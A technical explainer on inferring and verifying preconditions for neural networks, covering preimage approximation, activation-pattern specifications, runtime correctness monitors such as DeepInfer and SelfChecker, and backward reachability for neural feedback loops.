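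More inputs also make the volume extremely sensitive to small changes in the range of each input. If each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.07 instead of 0.06, the volume of the input box grows by a factor of about 10⁵². On the digit classifier, the number of pieces needed for 75% coverage rose from 2 at 0.06 to 40 at 0.07, 290 at 0.08 and 563 at 0.09. The run at 0.09 took six minutes.

In another test, the pixels in a small patch could take any value while the rest of the image stayed fixed. For a 3 × 3 patch at the centre, one polytope gave full coverage. For a 4 × 4 patch there, PREMAP reached only 43% coverage with 678 polytopes. In the corner, it reached 86% with seven polytopes, even for a 7 × 7 patch. The corner of a digit image is background, which has little influence on the result, so varying its pixels makes fewer neurons unstable.

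### The largest networks so far

PREMAP2 extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Most of the gain came from a better way of choosing which neuron to split. PREMAP gives priority to neurons that divide the samples evenly, whereas PREMAP2 gives priority to those where the relaxation is least accurate. PREMAP2 also draws new samples as the pieces shrink. PREMAP draws its samples only once, so after ten even splits each piece has about a thousandth of them.

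Björklund and colleagues tested both tools on 32 × 32 colour images of traffic signs, with random patches between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels. They also included ProbSpec, a tool that only cuts inputs. The table shows how often each tool reached 90% coverage within ten minutes, leaving out the cases that needed no splitting:

| Tool | Fully connected network, 900 hidden neurons | Convolutional network |
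|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 4% | 5% |
| PREMAP | 32% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 | 79% | 68% |

The convolutional network has about 33,700 ReLUs, 28,800 of them in the first layer. It is much larger than the networks of 20 or so neurons on which researchers have compared approximations with exact preimages, but the problem is easier than that size suggests. Only 27 to 108 of each image's 3,072 inputs vary. Each neuron in the first layer takes its input from a 3 × 3 window, so the largest patch can affect at most 2,048 of the layer's 28,800 neurons. The results therefore describe which patches are harmless on one particular image. A precondition for all images would have to let every pixel vary.

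Kotha and colleagues also tested INVPROP on a much larger network, an object detector with 167,000 neurons. They added it to a robustness verifier, which then proved 54 of 116 difficult properties instead of 48. They did not compute a preimage for this network. The postcondition in these tests described a wrong answer, and the verifier only had to show that its preimage was empty, which is much easier than describing a large preimage accurately.

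Björklund and colleagues leave larger convolutional networks and transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work. Even for images, the method would have to handle far more inputs. Image classifiers commonly take 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Transformers also multiply values that both depend on the input, so the method would need linear bounds for products as well as for activation functions. For a language model, it isn't clear what coverage should mean, since the input is a sequence of separate symbols and has no volume. A tool could count sequences or weight them by likelihood, but almost all possible sequences are gibberish, and someone would have to decide which ones matter.

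## Learning a network's precondition from examples

Linear relaxation works poorly when every pixel of an image may vary. For programs, a tool can learn a precondition from test runs instead of reasoning through the code. It chooses features, labels each run good or bad, fits a formula, and checks it. The same procedure works for a neural network, but some steps become easier and others harder.

Labelling becomes easier. If the postcondition concerns the network's own output, such as "the predicted class is 2", the tool only has to run the network and look at the output. A network cannot loop forever or overflow a buffer unnoticed, so it doesn't need a time limit or a memory checker. (If the postcondition is that the prediction is correct, somebody also has to supply the right answers.)

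Choosing features is much harder for a neural network than for a program. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues needed 19 features, mostly comparisons between pairs of variables, for a C function with two strings. The pixels of a digit image give more than 300,000 pairs, and whether one pixel is brighter than another reveals very little about whether the image shows a 2. A formula over pixels would have to be very long, or it would fit only the images used to learn it. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification in terms of the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the task by hand.

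Researchers often use closeness to a known input instead, such as "no pixel differs from this image by more than 0.05". A verifier can handle such a condition, but it covers very little. Geng and colleagues compared images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the closest pair differed by much more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, so the condition excludes every other image of the same digit in the collection.

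### DeepSafe: clusters as candidate preconditions

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, tried larger regions. Their tool groups the known inputs with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. It starts with one group per class and keeps splitting any group with mixed labels until every group has a single label. Each cluster then gives a candidate precondition:

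distance from the cluster's centre ≤ r

Here r is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. The postcondition is that no other label scores higher than the cluster's own. The verifier Reluplex checks one other label at a time, so it can prove that the network never confuses left with right in some region even if it cannot rule out other mistakes.

For one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, DeepSafe produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

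| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved for every rival label | 18 |
| Proved for some labels, timed out on the others | 9 |
| Timed out on every label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

(These add up to only 36.) On MNIST, Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the clusters they checked.

The 18 proofs cover less than they seem to. Reluplex cannot handle Euclidean distance, so Gopinath and colleagues checked only the points whose absolute differences from the centre, across all inputs, sum to at most r. With five inputs, that region has about 5% of the volume of the Euclidean ball of radius r. DeepSafe also chooses its regions from the labelled data alone, so they may not match the network's decision boundaries.

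### Prophecy: neurons as features

A trained network already computes quantities that help it tell the classes apart, and whether a neuron is on or off is a ready-made feature. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use these features in a method now known as Prophecy. Their example is a network with two hidden layers:

```
a  = ReLU(x1 − x2)
b  = ReLU(x1 + x2)
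c  = ReLU(0.5 × a − 0.2 × b)
d  = ReLU(−0.5 × a + 0.1 × b)
y1 = c − d
y2 = d − c
```

The postcondition is y1 > y2, which means that the network predicts class 1. Prophecy runs the network on some inputs and records the state of each neuron in one layer, here the first:

| x1, x2 | a | b | y1 > y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | on | off | yes |
| 1, −1 | on | off | yes |
| 1, 0 | on | on | yes |
| 4, 3 | on | on | no |
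| 0, 1 | off | on | no |

Prophecy then fits a decision tree, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did for C functions. Each path through the tree is a pattern of neuron states. Prophecy discards "a on, b on" because that path contains both a good and a bad run, and keeps "a on, b off". The kept pattern means that the inputs satisfy x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

This pattern is easy to prove by hand. If b is off, c = 0.5 × a, which is positive, and d is 0. So y1 is positive and y2 is negative.

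The pattern leaves out good inputs such as (1, 0), which has the same neuron states as the bad input (4, 3). PIE would build a new feature to separate such inputs, whereas Prophecy can use a later layer, where neuron c is on for (1, 0) and off for (4, 3). "c on" is the exact weakest precondition, because d is always off when c is on, and y1 cannot exceed y2 when c is off.

Prophecy produces two kinds of condition:

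- An **input property** fixes the state of some neurons and of every neuron that feeds into them. The value of each of these neurons is then a linear expression in the inputs, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities and describes a convex region. "a on, b off" is an input property.
- A **layer property** fixes neurons in only one layer. It can combine many convex regions, one for each possible pattern in the earlier layers. "c on" is a layer property that covers good inputs with b off and with b on.

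Prophecy can also find an input property from a single good input. It starts by requiring every neuron to have the same state as it does for that input. It then drops this requirement one layer at a time, starting with the last, for as long as the verifier can still prove the postcondition. When a proof fails, it restores the requirement for that layer and tries to drop it one neuron at a time. This takes at most one verifier call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer.

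On/off states are not always enough to guarantee the postcondition. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, h1 and h2 are both on at (0.75, 0.25), where y = 1.5, and at (0.25, 0), where y = 0.5. No on/off pattern guarantees y ≥ 1, and there is no later hidden layer to try. Gopinath and colleagues add the postcondition to the pattern, which gives "both on, and 2 × x1 ≥ 1", the first row of the exact calculation. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that also compares neuron values with learned thresholds. In the two-neuron network, "h1 ≥ 1" would be sufficient, since h2 is never negative.

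### How many patterns Prophecy proved

The 2019 experiments included one of the ACAS Xu networks. Learning from 384,221 inputs took less than five minutes and produced about 45,000 patterns across five layers. Gopinath and colleagues report proving one layer property, for the advice "clear of conflict". The learned pattern matched 109,417 of the inputs, but Reluplex could not prove it in that form.

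When a proof fails, Prophecy strengthens the pattern by also fixing the state of every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the matching inputs. If that fails too, it copies the state of the whole layer from one matching input, and if this also fails, it discards the pattern. The aircraft pattern needed two rounds of strengthening, after which the proof took under five minutes. One proven version fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it may match far fewer inputs than the original pattern.

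They also derived 3,600 input properties from this layer pattern and proved all of them, in about a minute each. But these properties cover only 5,532 of the known inputs, or about 1.5 per property. Attempts to prove other patterns with many matching inputs timed out after 12 hours. Because the proved properties are so narrow, the 3,600 proofs don't show that most learned patterns can be proved.

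Layer properties are also useful in larger proofs, because each is a precondition for the rest of the network and can serve as the intermediate condition in Dijkstra's rule for sequences. To prove that every input in a region A leads to the result B, a verifier can prove that A guarantees the pattern and that the pattern guarantees B. For one aircraft requirement, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. For two harder requirements, direct proofs took 5 hours and more than 12 hours. The pattern covered only some of the inputs in these cases, so Gopinath and colleagues split the proofs into parallel jobs. The longest jobs took 1.5 hours and just over 2 hours, respectively, though the total computing time may not have fallen.

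The 2025 version automatically calls a newer verifier, Marabou. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule uses a layer with one neuron per digit, apparently the output layer, so it adds little to the postcondition. A rule for the digit 2, on the layer before that, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

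These proofs also apply only within a box around the matching training images, where each pixel stays between its lowest and highest value in those images. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and may end up with a single image, in which case the final proof shows only what running the network on that image would show.

A large network also has so many neurons that some will fit the examples by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues tried the 2025 tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 values per image for 497 images and learned a rule for when CLIP classifies an image correctly. The rule had no exceptions in the training data, but CLIP was right on only 67% of the test images that satisfied it. The published figures imply CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, which is also 67%, so the rule was no better than assuming CLIP is always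 right.

### One pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues use a simpler learner that finds one pattern per class across all the hidden layers. For the digit 1, it runs the network on the training images of 1 and counts how often each neuron is on. It keeps the neurons that are on, or off, for at least a chosen share of the images. If that share is 100%, this is the same rule Daikon uses for programs, which is to keep only what is true of every good run.

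Lowering the share adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. The MNIST test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1:

| Required share | Images of 1 that match | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At 100%, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that matched both patterns. Since the network assigns each input only one class, at most one of the ten patterns could be a sufficient precondition. At 99%, they proved that no input can match two patterns. They also used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible image matching the pattern for 1 as a 1.

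That pattern matches 84% of the test images of 1, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. For the other digits, the 99% patterns match between 71% and 82%.

A proof often does not need all these neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start from such a pattern and try to release its neurons, which weakens the precondition. These are their results for the digit 0 on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons:

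| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Release neurons one at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Use random sampling to choose neurons | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Use adversarial examples to choose neurons | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. The random method uses less than 5% of the verifier calls but loses about six percentage points of coverage.

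The 98.8% is impressive because the proof lets every pixel vary over its full range, whereas PREMAP limited the size of pixel changes or varied only a small patch. The pattern makes the proof easier for the verifier by fixing the state of almost half the neurons in advance. But the coverage figures aren't comparable, because PREMAP measures volume, while Geng and colleagues count real test images.

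The method still depends on a verifier that can handle the network. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, patterns for the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers could only be estimated, not proved. The patterns matched about 40% of the training images in each class on average and rejected every adversarial example in the experiment. But the experiment used standard attacks, which are designed only to change the prediction, and an attacker who also tried to match the pattern might succeed.

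### Explanations as sufficient preconditions

A learned pattern describes a group of inputs, but a user may only want to know what led to one prediction. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) explains a single prediction with a set of input values, such as certain pixels of an image. If those values stay fixed and each of the others changes by at most ε, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. The fixed values and the bounds on the rest form a sufficient precondition for that prediction.

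In the two-neuron network, the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.2 gives y = 1.2. The bound from linear relaxation is y ≥ 2 × x1, so fixing x1 = 0.6 guarantees y ≥ 1.2 for every x2 between −1 and 1. Fixing only x2 = 0.2 does not guarantee y ≥ 1, because x1 = 0 would give y = 0.2. The explanation for y ≥ 1 is therefore x1 = 0.6.

VeriX finds an explanation by releasing the input values one at a time:

1. Let the next value vary by up to ε, together with all the values released so far.
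2. Use a verifier to check whether the prediction can change.
3. If it can't, leave the value released. If it can, fix the value permanently and save the counterexample, which shows a change that would alter the prediction.

No single value can be removed from the finished explanation, but the explanation depends on the order of the checks. For example, the two-neuron network might have inputs x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9, with ε = 0.3 and the postcondition y ≥ 1. Either value can vary alone without violating the postcondition, but if both vary, they can reach x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.6, where y = 0.9. If VeriX releases x1 first, the explanation is x2 = 0.9, and if it releases x2 first, the explanation is x1 = 0.6. On larger inputs, a poor order can also make the explanation longer, so VeriX chooses the order by estimating how sensitive the prediction is to each value. Its successor, VeriX+, produces smaller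 explanations in less time, according to *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024).

VeriX's explanation for an image of a 2 included parts of the digit and some background pixels, because brightening those pixels might turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. A method that highlights only the digit's strokes would miss that the background matters.

An explanation is very narrow as a general precondition because it applies only to inputs with exactly the same fixed values. In the two-neuron network, x1 = 0.6 is a line with no area, while the condition x1 ≥ 0.5 covers 80% of the exact preimage.

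### Conditions that a caller cannot check in advance

A caller cannot check a condition on hidden neurons without running the network at least as far as those neurons. A caller who only wants to know which class the network will predict might as well finish the run and look at the answer.

But the program can still check the condition during the run, when the network computes the neurons' values anyway. If an input matches a proven pattern, the program can stop and return the guaranteed class without computing the remaining layers. In the 2019 experiments, Gopinath and colleagues did this with unproven patterns on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers. This cut the running time by 22% and lowered the accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Proven patterns would not have changed the accuracy.

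A monitor can also raise an alarm when an input matches no pattern. The prediction may still be correct, because the patterns are sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, but the program could pass the input to a person or a slower system. The 2025 version of Prophecy has a monitoring command that marks each prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

A caller who has to decide before running the network needs a condition on the inputs. Gopinath and colleagues can derive one by fitting a box inside an input property, which gives a separate range for each input. In one box for the aircraft network, the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976 and the other four inputs are also within certain limits. A caller can easily check these limits, but two of the four inputs must each have an exact value. Of the 20 further boxes in the paper's appendix,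 18 also require an exact value for at least one input, partly because the method never extends a box beyond the known inputs that match the pattern.

A subroutine's precondition can also carry over to a replacement subroutine, but a condition on hidden neurons doesn't carry over to a retrained network, whose neurons may respond to different things. Someone has to learn and prove the patterns again. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this by deriving specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can check them against what they know about the task.

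## Inferring preconditions for correct predictions

The conditions for networks so far guarantee a property of the output, such as which class a network predicts, but people who rely on a prediction usually want to know whether it is correct. Suppose a network predicts from eight measurements whether a patient has diabetes. A tool can check that the network's output is "yes", but it can't determine from the network alone whether the patient has diabetes.

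The postcondition "the prediction is correct" means N(x) = t, where N is the network, x the input and t the true label. Since t appears nowhere in the network, a backward calculation has nothing to start from. In a program, a crash labels the run as bad. For a classifier, people have to supply the labels, and they normally do so only for data collected before the network goes into use. (If the right answer arrived with every new input, nobody would need the network.)

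Even with unlimited labels, an exact precondition may not exist. Two patients can have the same eight measurements even though only one of them has diabetes. The network gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. No condition can then be both sufficient and necessary, as with a nondeterministic program.

Researchers therefore replace the truth with something a program can measure, and then test how well the substitute predicts errors.

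### How DeepInfer derives its conditions

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents a tool called DeepInfer. The tool uses a high output as a proxy for a correct prediction, and the postcondition in the experiments is that the output is at least 0.95.

This postcondition is a poor test of whether a prediction is correct. In the worked example, the network has a single output between 0 and 1. If an output near 0 means "no diabetes", then 0.02 is a confident and possibly correct answer, yet it violates the postcondition. An output of 0.99 satisfies the postcondition even if the patient is healthy.

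DeepInfer moves the postcondition back through the network with one rule for each kind of layer. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, and the result must be at least n, the published rules are:

- **Linear layer.** The precondition is x ≥ γn − b, where γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ. This is the least-squares formula for undoing a multiplication by W.
- **Sigmoid layer.** The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The rule replaces n by ln(n/(1 − n)), the number that the sigmoid turns into n, and continues as for a linear layer. For 0.95 this number is about 2.94.
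- **ReLU layer.** The rule adds a second condition, x ≥ γ(−b), which apparently serves to keep the neurons on.

At the first layer, this gives a separate lower bound for each input feature. DeepInfer then counts violations:

1. On a validation set, which is data held back from training, it counts how often each feature falls below its bound. The average of these counts is the threshold.
2. On new data, it counts the violations of each feature again and compares each count with the threshold.
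3. A small decision tree gives the verdict. If no feature exceeds the threshold, or fewer features exceed it than stay within it, the verdict is "correct". If more features exceed it, the verdict is "incorrect", and a tie is "uncertain".

None of these steps uses a true label. The algorithm as published also can't work on single predictions. One patient can violate each bound at most once, but the counts for a whole dataset are much larger. For one diabetes model, 153 patients produced 192 violations across eight features, an average of 24 per feature. The tool must scale the counts in some way that Ahmed and colleagues do not explain.

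### Why these are not weakest preconditions

Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as a weakest precondition in Dijkstra's sense. Dijkstra's rule for assignments would simply give Wx + b ≥ n, which is already exact. DeepInfer's rules go on to solve this for each input separately, and that step fails even for a layer with one input:

| Layer | Postcondition | Weakest precondition | Published rule |
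|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x + 1 | y ≥ 5 | x ≥ 2 | x ≥ 1.5 |
| y = −x | y ≥ 1 | x ≤ −1 | x ≥ −1 |

In the first row, the rule divides by the weight and then subtracts the bias, but it should subtract first. The input 1.5 satisfies the inferred condition, but gives a y of only 4. In the second row, the rule keeps the ≥ sign, although dividing by a negative number should reverse it.

Another problem is that WᵀW has no inverse when a layer has more inputs than outputs. For y = x1 − x2, WᵀW has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't be inverted. Ahmed and colleagues' own example has two such layers, one with 12 inputs and eight outputs and one with eight inputs and one output. The first layer in their example has eight inputs and 12 biases, so the rule would have to subtract a list of 12 numbers from a list of eight.

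Software can still return numbers in such cases, for instance by using the pseudo-inverse, a standard replacement for a missing inverse. Among all the inputs that give the required output, the pseudo-inverse picks the one closest to zero. For y = 1 this is (0.5, −0.5), so the rule would turn y ≥ 1 into "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.5". Two points are enough to test this condition:

| x1, x2 | y | Meets y ≥ 1 | Meets the inferred condition |
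|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 3 | −2.5 | no | yes |
| 0.9, −0.6 | 1.5 | yes | no |

The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. Changing the two lower bounds would not help. A larger x2 makes y smaller, so any pair of lower bounds admits bad inputs with a very large x2 and excludes good inputs with a very small x2. The weakest precondition, x1 ≥ x2 + 1, relates the two inputs, which separate bounds cannot do. The exact methods for small networks keep such relations and could compute the true preimage of "at least 0.95", but that preimage would still not show which predictions are correct.

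### The reported results

A faulty derivation can still produce numbers that happen to predict errors, so the experiments need to be assessed separately. Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that answer yes-or-no questions: 12 about bank customers, nine about credit risk in Germany, four about diabetes and four about house prices. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker, an older tool.

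Recall is the share of positive cases that a tool finds. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Here "positive" means that the network's prediction is correct, and an "uncertain" verdict counts as "incorrect". A tool that approves every prediction would therefore have a perfect recall of 1. The table compares DeepInfer with such a tool, using the published counts for the first model in each group:

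| Model | Wrong predictions | Flagged by DeepInfer | F1 of DeepInfer | F1 of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (PD1) | 34 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| House prices (HP1) | 145 | 18 | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| Bank customers (BM1) | 1,044 | 60 | 0.649 | 0.673 |
| German credit (GC1) | 2 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

DeepInfer missed 33 of the 34 wrong diabetes predictions, and these are the cases in which a user needs a warning.

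Two of the paper's tables also contradict each other. For another diabetes model, DeepInfer approves 37 of 153 predictions in one table and all 153 in the next. The model was right 111 times, so approving 37 predictions would give a recall of at most 33%, but the second table reports 100%.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions, and of 0.98 between satisfied conditions and correct predictions. The published totals for the 29 models give almost the same correlations, 0.89 and 0.98. But these totals depend mostly on the size of the dataset. The bank dataset has 2,116 rows and the others have 153 to 292, so all four counts are much higher for the bank models. Among the 12 bank models alone, the correlation between violations and wrong predictions is about −0.4.

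### SelfChecker: comparing layers with the training data

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) introduced SelfChecker, which uses similarity to the training data as a proxy for correctness. For each class and layer, it estimates how densely the training examples fill the space of neuron values. It does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves up. For a new input, SelfChecker finds the class at each layer whose examples are densest around the input's neuron values. It raises an alarm if this class differs from the network's final prediction at most of the selected layers.

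*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) says SelfChecker's developers reported alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and only 2.04% of correct ones for popular image datasets. The comparison with DeepInfer used 29 small models of a very different kind. SelfChecker crashed on five of them and gave the same verdict for every input on 15 others. Its developers told Ahmed and colleagues that they had tested it on image classifiers with more than eight layers. The scores of 0.59 and 0.52 are therefore weak evidence of how well the idea works on the kind of network it was meant for.

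### Repeating the DeepInfer experiments

Pinconschi and colleagues also tried to reproduce DeepInfer's results. They matched the verdict counts for diabetes and house prices, but only some of the others. Each model had its own copy of the script, and some copies lacked a branch that the others had. The credit scripts read some values from a file instead of computing them. For the bank model BM1, Ahmed and colleagues had reported 1,072 correct predictions out of 2,116, which would be an accuracy of 51%, but Pinconschi and colleagues counted 1,713, which fits the model's stated accuracy of 81%. They concluded that they could not reliably reproduce the table behind the recall and F1 scores.

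They then prepared new test sets for the same 29 models and added a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They also included Prophecy, which two of them had helped develop. Here it uses one decision tree per layer to predict whether the network's answer is right, and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

They ranked the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. On the tabular data, DeepInfer came first with an average of 0.41, followed by SelfChecker with 0.33 and Prophecy with 0.31.

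This ranking is doubtful because the counts behind it are inconsistent. BM1 made 202 wrong predictions on the new test set, so the wrong predictions that DeepInfer flagged (true positives) and those it missed (false negatives) should add up to 202. The published counts add up to 648. The published false positives and false negatives do add up to 202, and for every other model they also add up to its number of wrong predictions, both for DeepInfer and for Prophecy. Most likely, somebody swapped the true and false positives. Swapping them back lowers DeepInfer's coefficient for BM1 from 0.59 to 0.04.

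The next table applies this correction to DeepInfer and Prophecy and adds up the counts for all 29 tabular models. "Uncertain" counts as flagged.

| Tool | Tabular: wrong predictions flagged | Tabular: correct predictions flagged | Images: wrong predictions flagged | Images: correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 47% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
| Prophecy | 47% | 17% | 73% | 19% |
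| SelfChecker | – | – | 64% | 3% |

If the correction is right, DeepInfer's verdicts on tabular data were no better than chance, since it flagged correct predictions as often as wrong ones. Prophecy's verdicts did help distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. SelfChecker's tabular results are missing because its counts don't match the number of errors for 16 of the 29 models.

DeepInfer did better on the images, but Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify it first. The original tool could not process images, so they placed the condition on an inner layer instead of on the input.

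### Conditions from the data alone

Another approach uses only the training data, not the network. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, look for arithmetic combinations of columns that hardly vary across a dataset. In a table of two-storey houses, for example, the total, ground-floor and upper-floor areas may each vary widely, but the total minus the other two is always close to 0. A new row with a total of 100, a ground floor of 80 and an upper floor of 60 breaks this pattern, although each number is ordinary by itself. Fariha and colleagues treat such a row as a sign that the model's prediction for it may be untrustworthy. The time to find these constraints grows linearly with the number of rows and cubically with the number of columns.

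These constraints can relate several inputs, which DeepInfer's separate bounds cannot. But like the conditions that Daikon infers from good runs, they describe what the data looked like, not where the model fails. A network that ignores the floor areas could price the strange house correctly and misjudge an ordinary one. Ahmed and colleagues object that two models trained on the same data get the same constraints, even if one makes many more mistakes.

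### Rules learned from wrong predictions

A learner can treat a model's wrong predictions on a labelled test set as bad runs. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Jürgen Cito and colleagues that learns readable rules for the data on which a model performs poorly. The negation of such a rule is a candidate precondition. For a credit model, the rule might be "under 25 and asking for more than 10,000", and the program would pass those applications to a person.

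This is the same procedure as learning a precondition for a C function, with human labels as the oracle. It uses actual mistakes, so it comes closer to the intended postcondition than a confidence level or a measure of similarity. But an accurate network produces few bad examples, especially on its own training data. Prophecy had this problem with the images, and flagged only 10% of the wrong predictions when trained on the original data. The 73% in the table comes from a second attempt, in which Pinconschi and colleagues balanced the training data between correct and wrong predictions. The share of correct predictions that it flagged also rose, from 1% to 19%.

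A tool can also easily test a program on a new input. But to determine whether "under 25" should be "under 27", it needs more labelled applicants aged 25 and 26, and it can't generate their repayment histories.

### Guarantees when the data change

A proven precondition gives a logical guarantee for every input that satisfies it, however rare. A learned rule for correct predictions can at best give a statistical guarantee. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, this guarantee puts an upper limit, at a given confidence level, on the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

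For example, suppose a rule accepts 300 fresh labelled inputs and the network is right on all of them. If the true error rate among accepted inputs were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The calculation fails if the learner has already used those 300 inputs, or if the rule is applied in practice to inputs from a different population.

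Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors built from training data apply mainly to inputs that follow the training distribution. When the inputs change, for instance because a bank starts lending to students, the methods react differently:

- Conformance constraints can detect the change, since Fariha and colleagues designed them partly for this purpose, but only if it breaks one of the stored patterns.
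- SelfChecker's layers each vote for the class with the highest density, even if the input is far from the training examples of every class. An alarm depends on whether the layers disagree.
- DeepInfer used lower bounds in these experiments, so an absurdly high value would never count as a violation.
- Rules learned from mistakes cover only the kinds of applicants that the labelled data contained.

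The correct prediction for the same input can also change. In a recession, applicants with the same income and savings may default more often than in a good year. All four methods would still give the same results, because they depend only on the inputs and the network. A proof that the network rates certain applicants as low-risk would remain valid, but many of those applicants might no longer be low-risk.

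A verifier can check correctness itself only when someone can state in advance the right answer for a whole set of inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Nobody can write such a rule for who will repay a loan, so a bank has to keep collecting outcomes and remeasuring the error rate.

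## Using a network's precondition in a control loop

A method's callers have to make sure that its precondition holds. A network that steers a vehicle has no such caller, because its input is the vehicle's current state, such as position and speed, which depends partly on the network's own earlier commands. The useful precondition is therefore a condition on the vehicle's starting state.

Such a system is called a neural feedback loop. At each time step, the network reads the state x and returns a command π(x), and the vehicle moves to the state f(x, π(x)). If T is a set of unsafe states, such as collisions, the states that lead into T in one step are

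P(T) = {x : f(x, π(x)) ∈ T}

This set, called the backprojection set, is the preimage of T under one pass through the loop. Applying P again gives the states that reach T in two steps, and so on. A vehicle that starts outside T and all these sets is safe.

### One step backwards

Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, over-approximate P(T) without running the network backwards. For systems whose motion is linear, a step works like this:

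1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted command leads into T.
2. Use linear relaxation to bound the network's commands within that box.
3. Find the smallest box that contains every state from which a command within those bounds leads into T. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for the lowest value and one for the highest.

Suppose a vehicle is x metres from a wall, with x between 0 and 8. At each step a network with a single ReLU moves it forward by v = ReLU(0.5 × x − 1), so the new distance is x − v. Being within 1 metre of the wall is unsafe.

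If x ≤ 2, the neuron is off and the vehicle stays where it is. If x > 2, the new distance is 0.5 × x + 1, which is more than 2. So the vehicle is unsafe only if it starts unsafe, and the exact P(T) is T itself, the interval [0, 1].

The approximate method gives a larger set. The vehicle can move at most 3 metres per step, so only states with x ≤ 4 could lead into T. For x between 0 and 4, the value entering the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line gives v ≤ x/4. The new distance is then at least 0.75 × x. This can be 1 or less only if x ≤ 1.33, so the method returns [0, 1.33].

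### The loop comes back

A network has no unbounded loops, but the control system around it does. As a program, the example is `while true do x := x − N(x)`, where N is the network. Repeating the calculation, with each result as the next target, gives:

| Steps before the collision | Exact set | Approximate set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.33] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1.82] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [0, 2.58] |
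| 4 | [0, 1] | [0, 3.80] |
| 5 | [0, 1] | [0, 5.87] |

For a vehicle that starts 3 metres from the wall, this proves safety for three steps and raises a false alarm at the fourth. The error from each step carries over to the next. As the target grows, the method also has to bound the network over a wider range, which loosens the bounds.

With several state variables, the boxes add errors of their own. Rober and colleagues tested a system with a position and a speed, where the network sets the acceleration. Working one step at a time, the final box had 25.5 times the area of the tightest possible box. Putting the constraints for all the steps into each linear program reduced this ratio to 5.7. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes an extra refinement pass that reduced it to 4 but took longer. Combining the steps would help in the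 wall example too, because the method also bounds the network again over each set it finds. On [0, 1.33] the neuron is always off, so the set for two steps would be about [0, 1.37] instead of [0, 1.82], and it would hardly grow after that.

A tool can get the exact set by repeating the first step with these tighter bounds. Every state that leads into T lies in [0, 1.33], and a vehicle in that range doesn't move, so the result shrinks to [0, 1].

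Rober and colleagues prove that if the approximate set for one step lies inside T, the sets for all earlier steps do too. The set has stopped growing, so it is a fixpoint. The tool can then stop calculating, and the proof covers any number of steps. Without such a result, the proof covers only the steps the tool has calculated.

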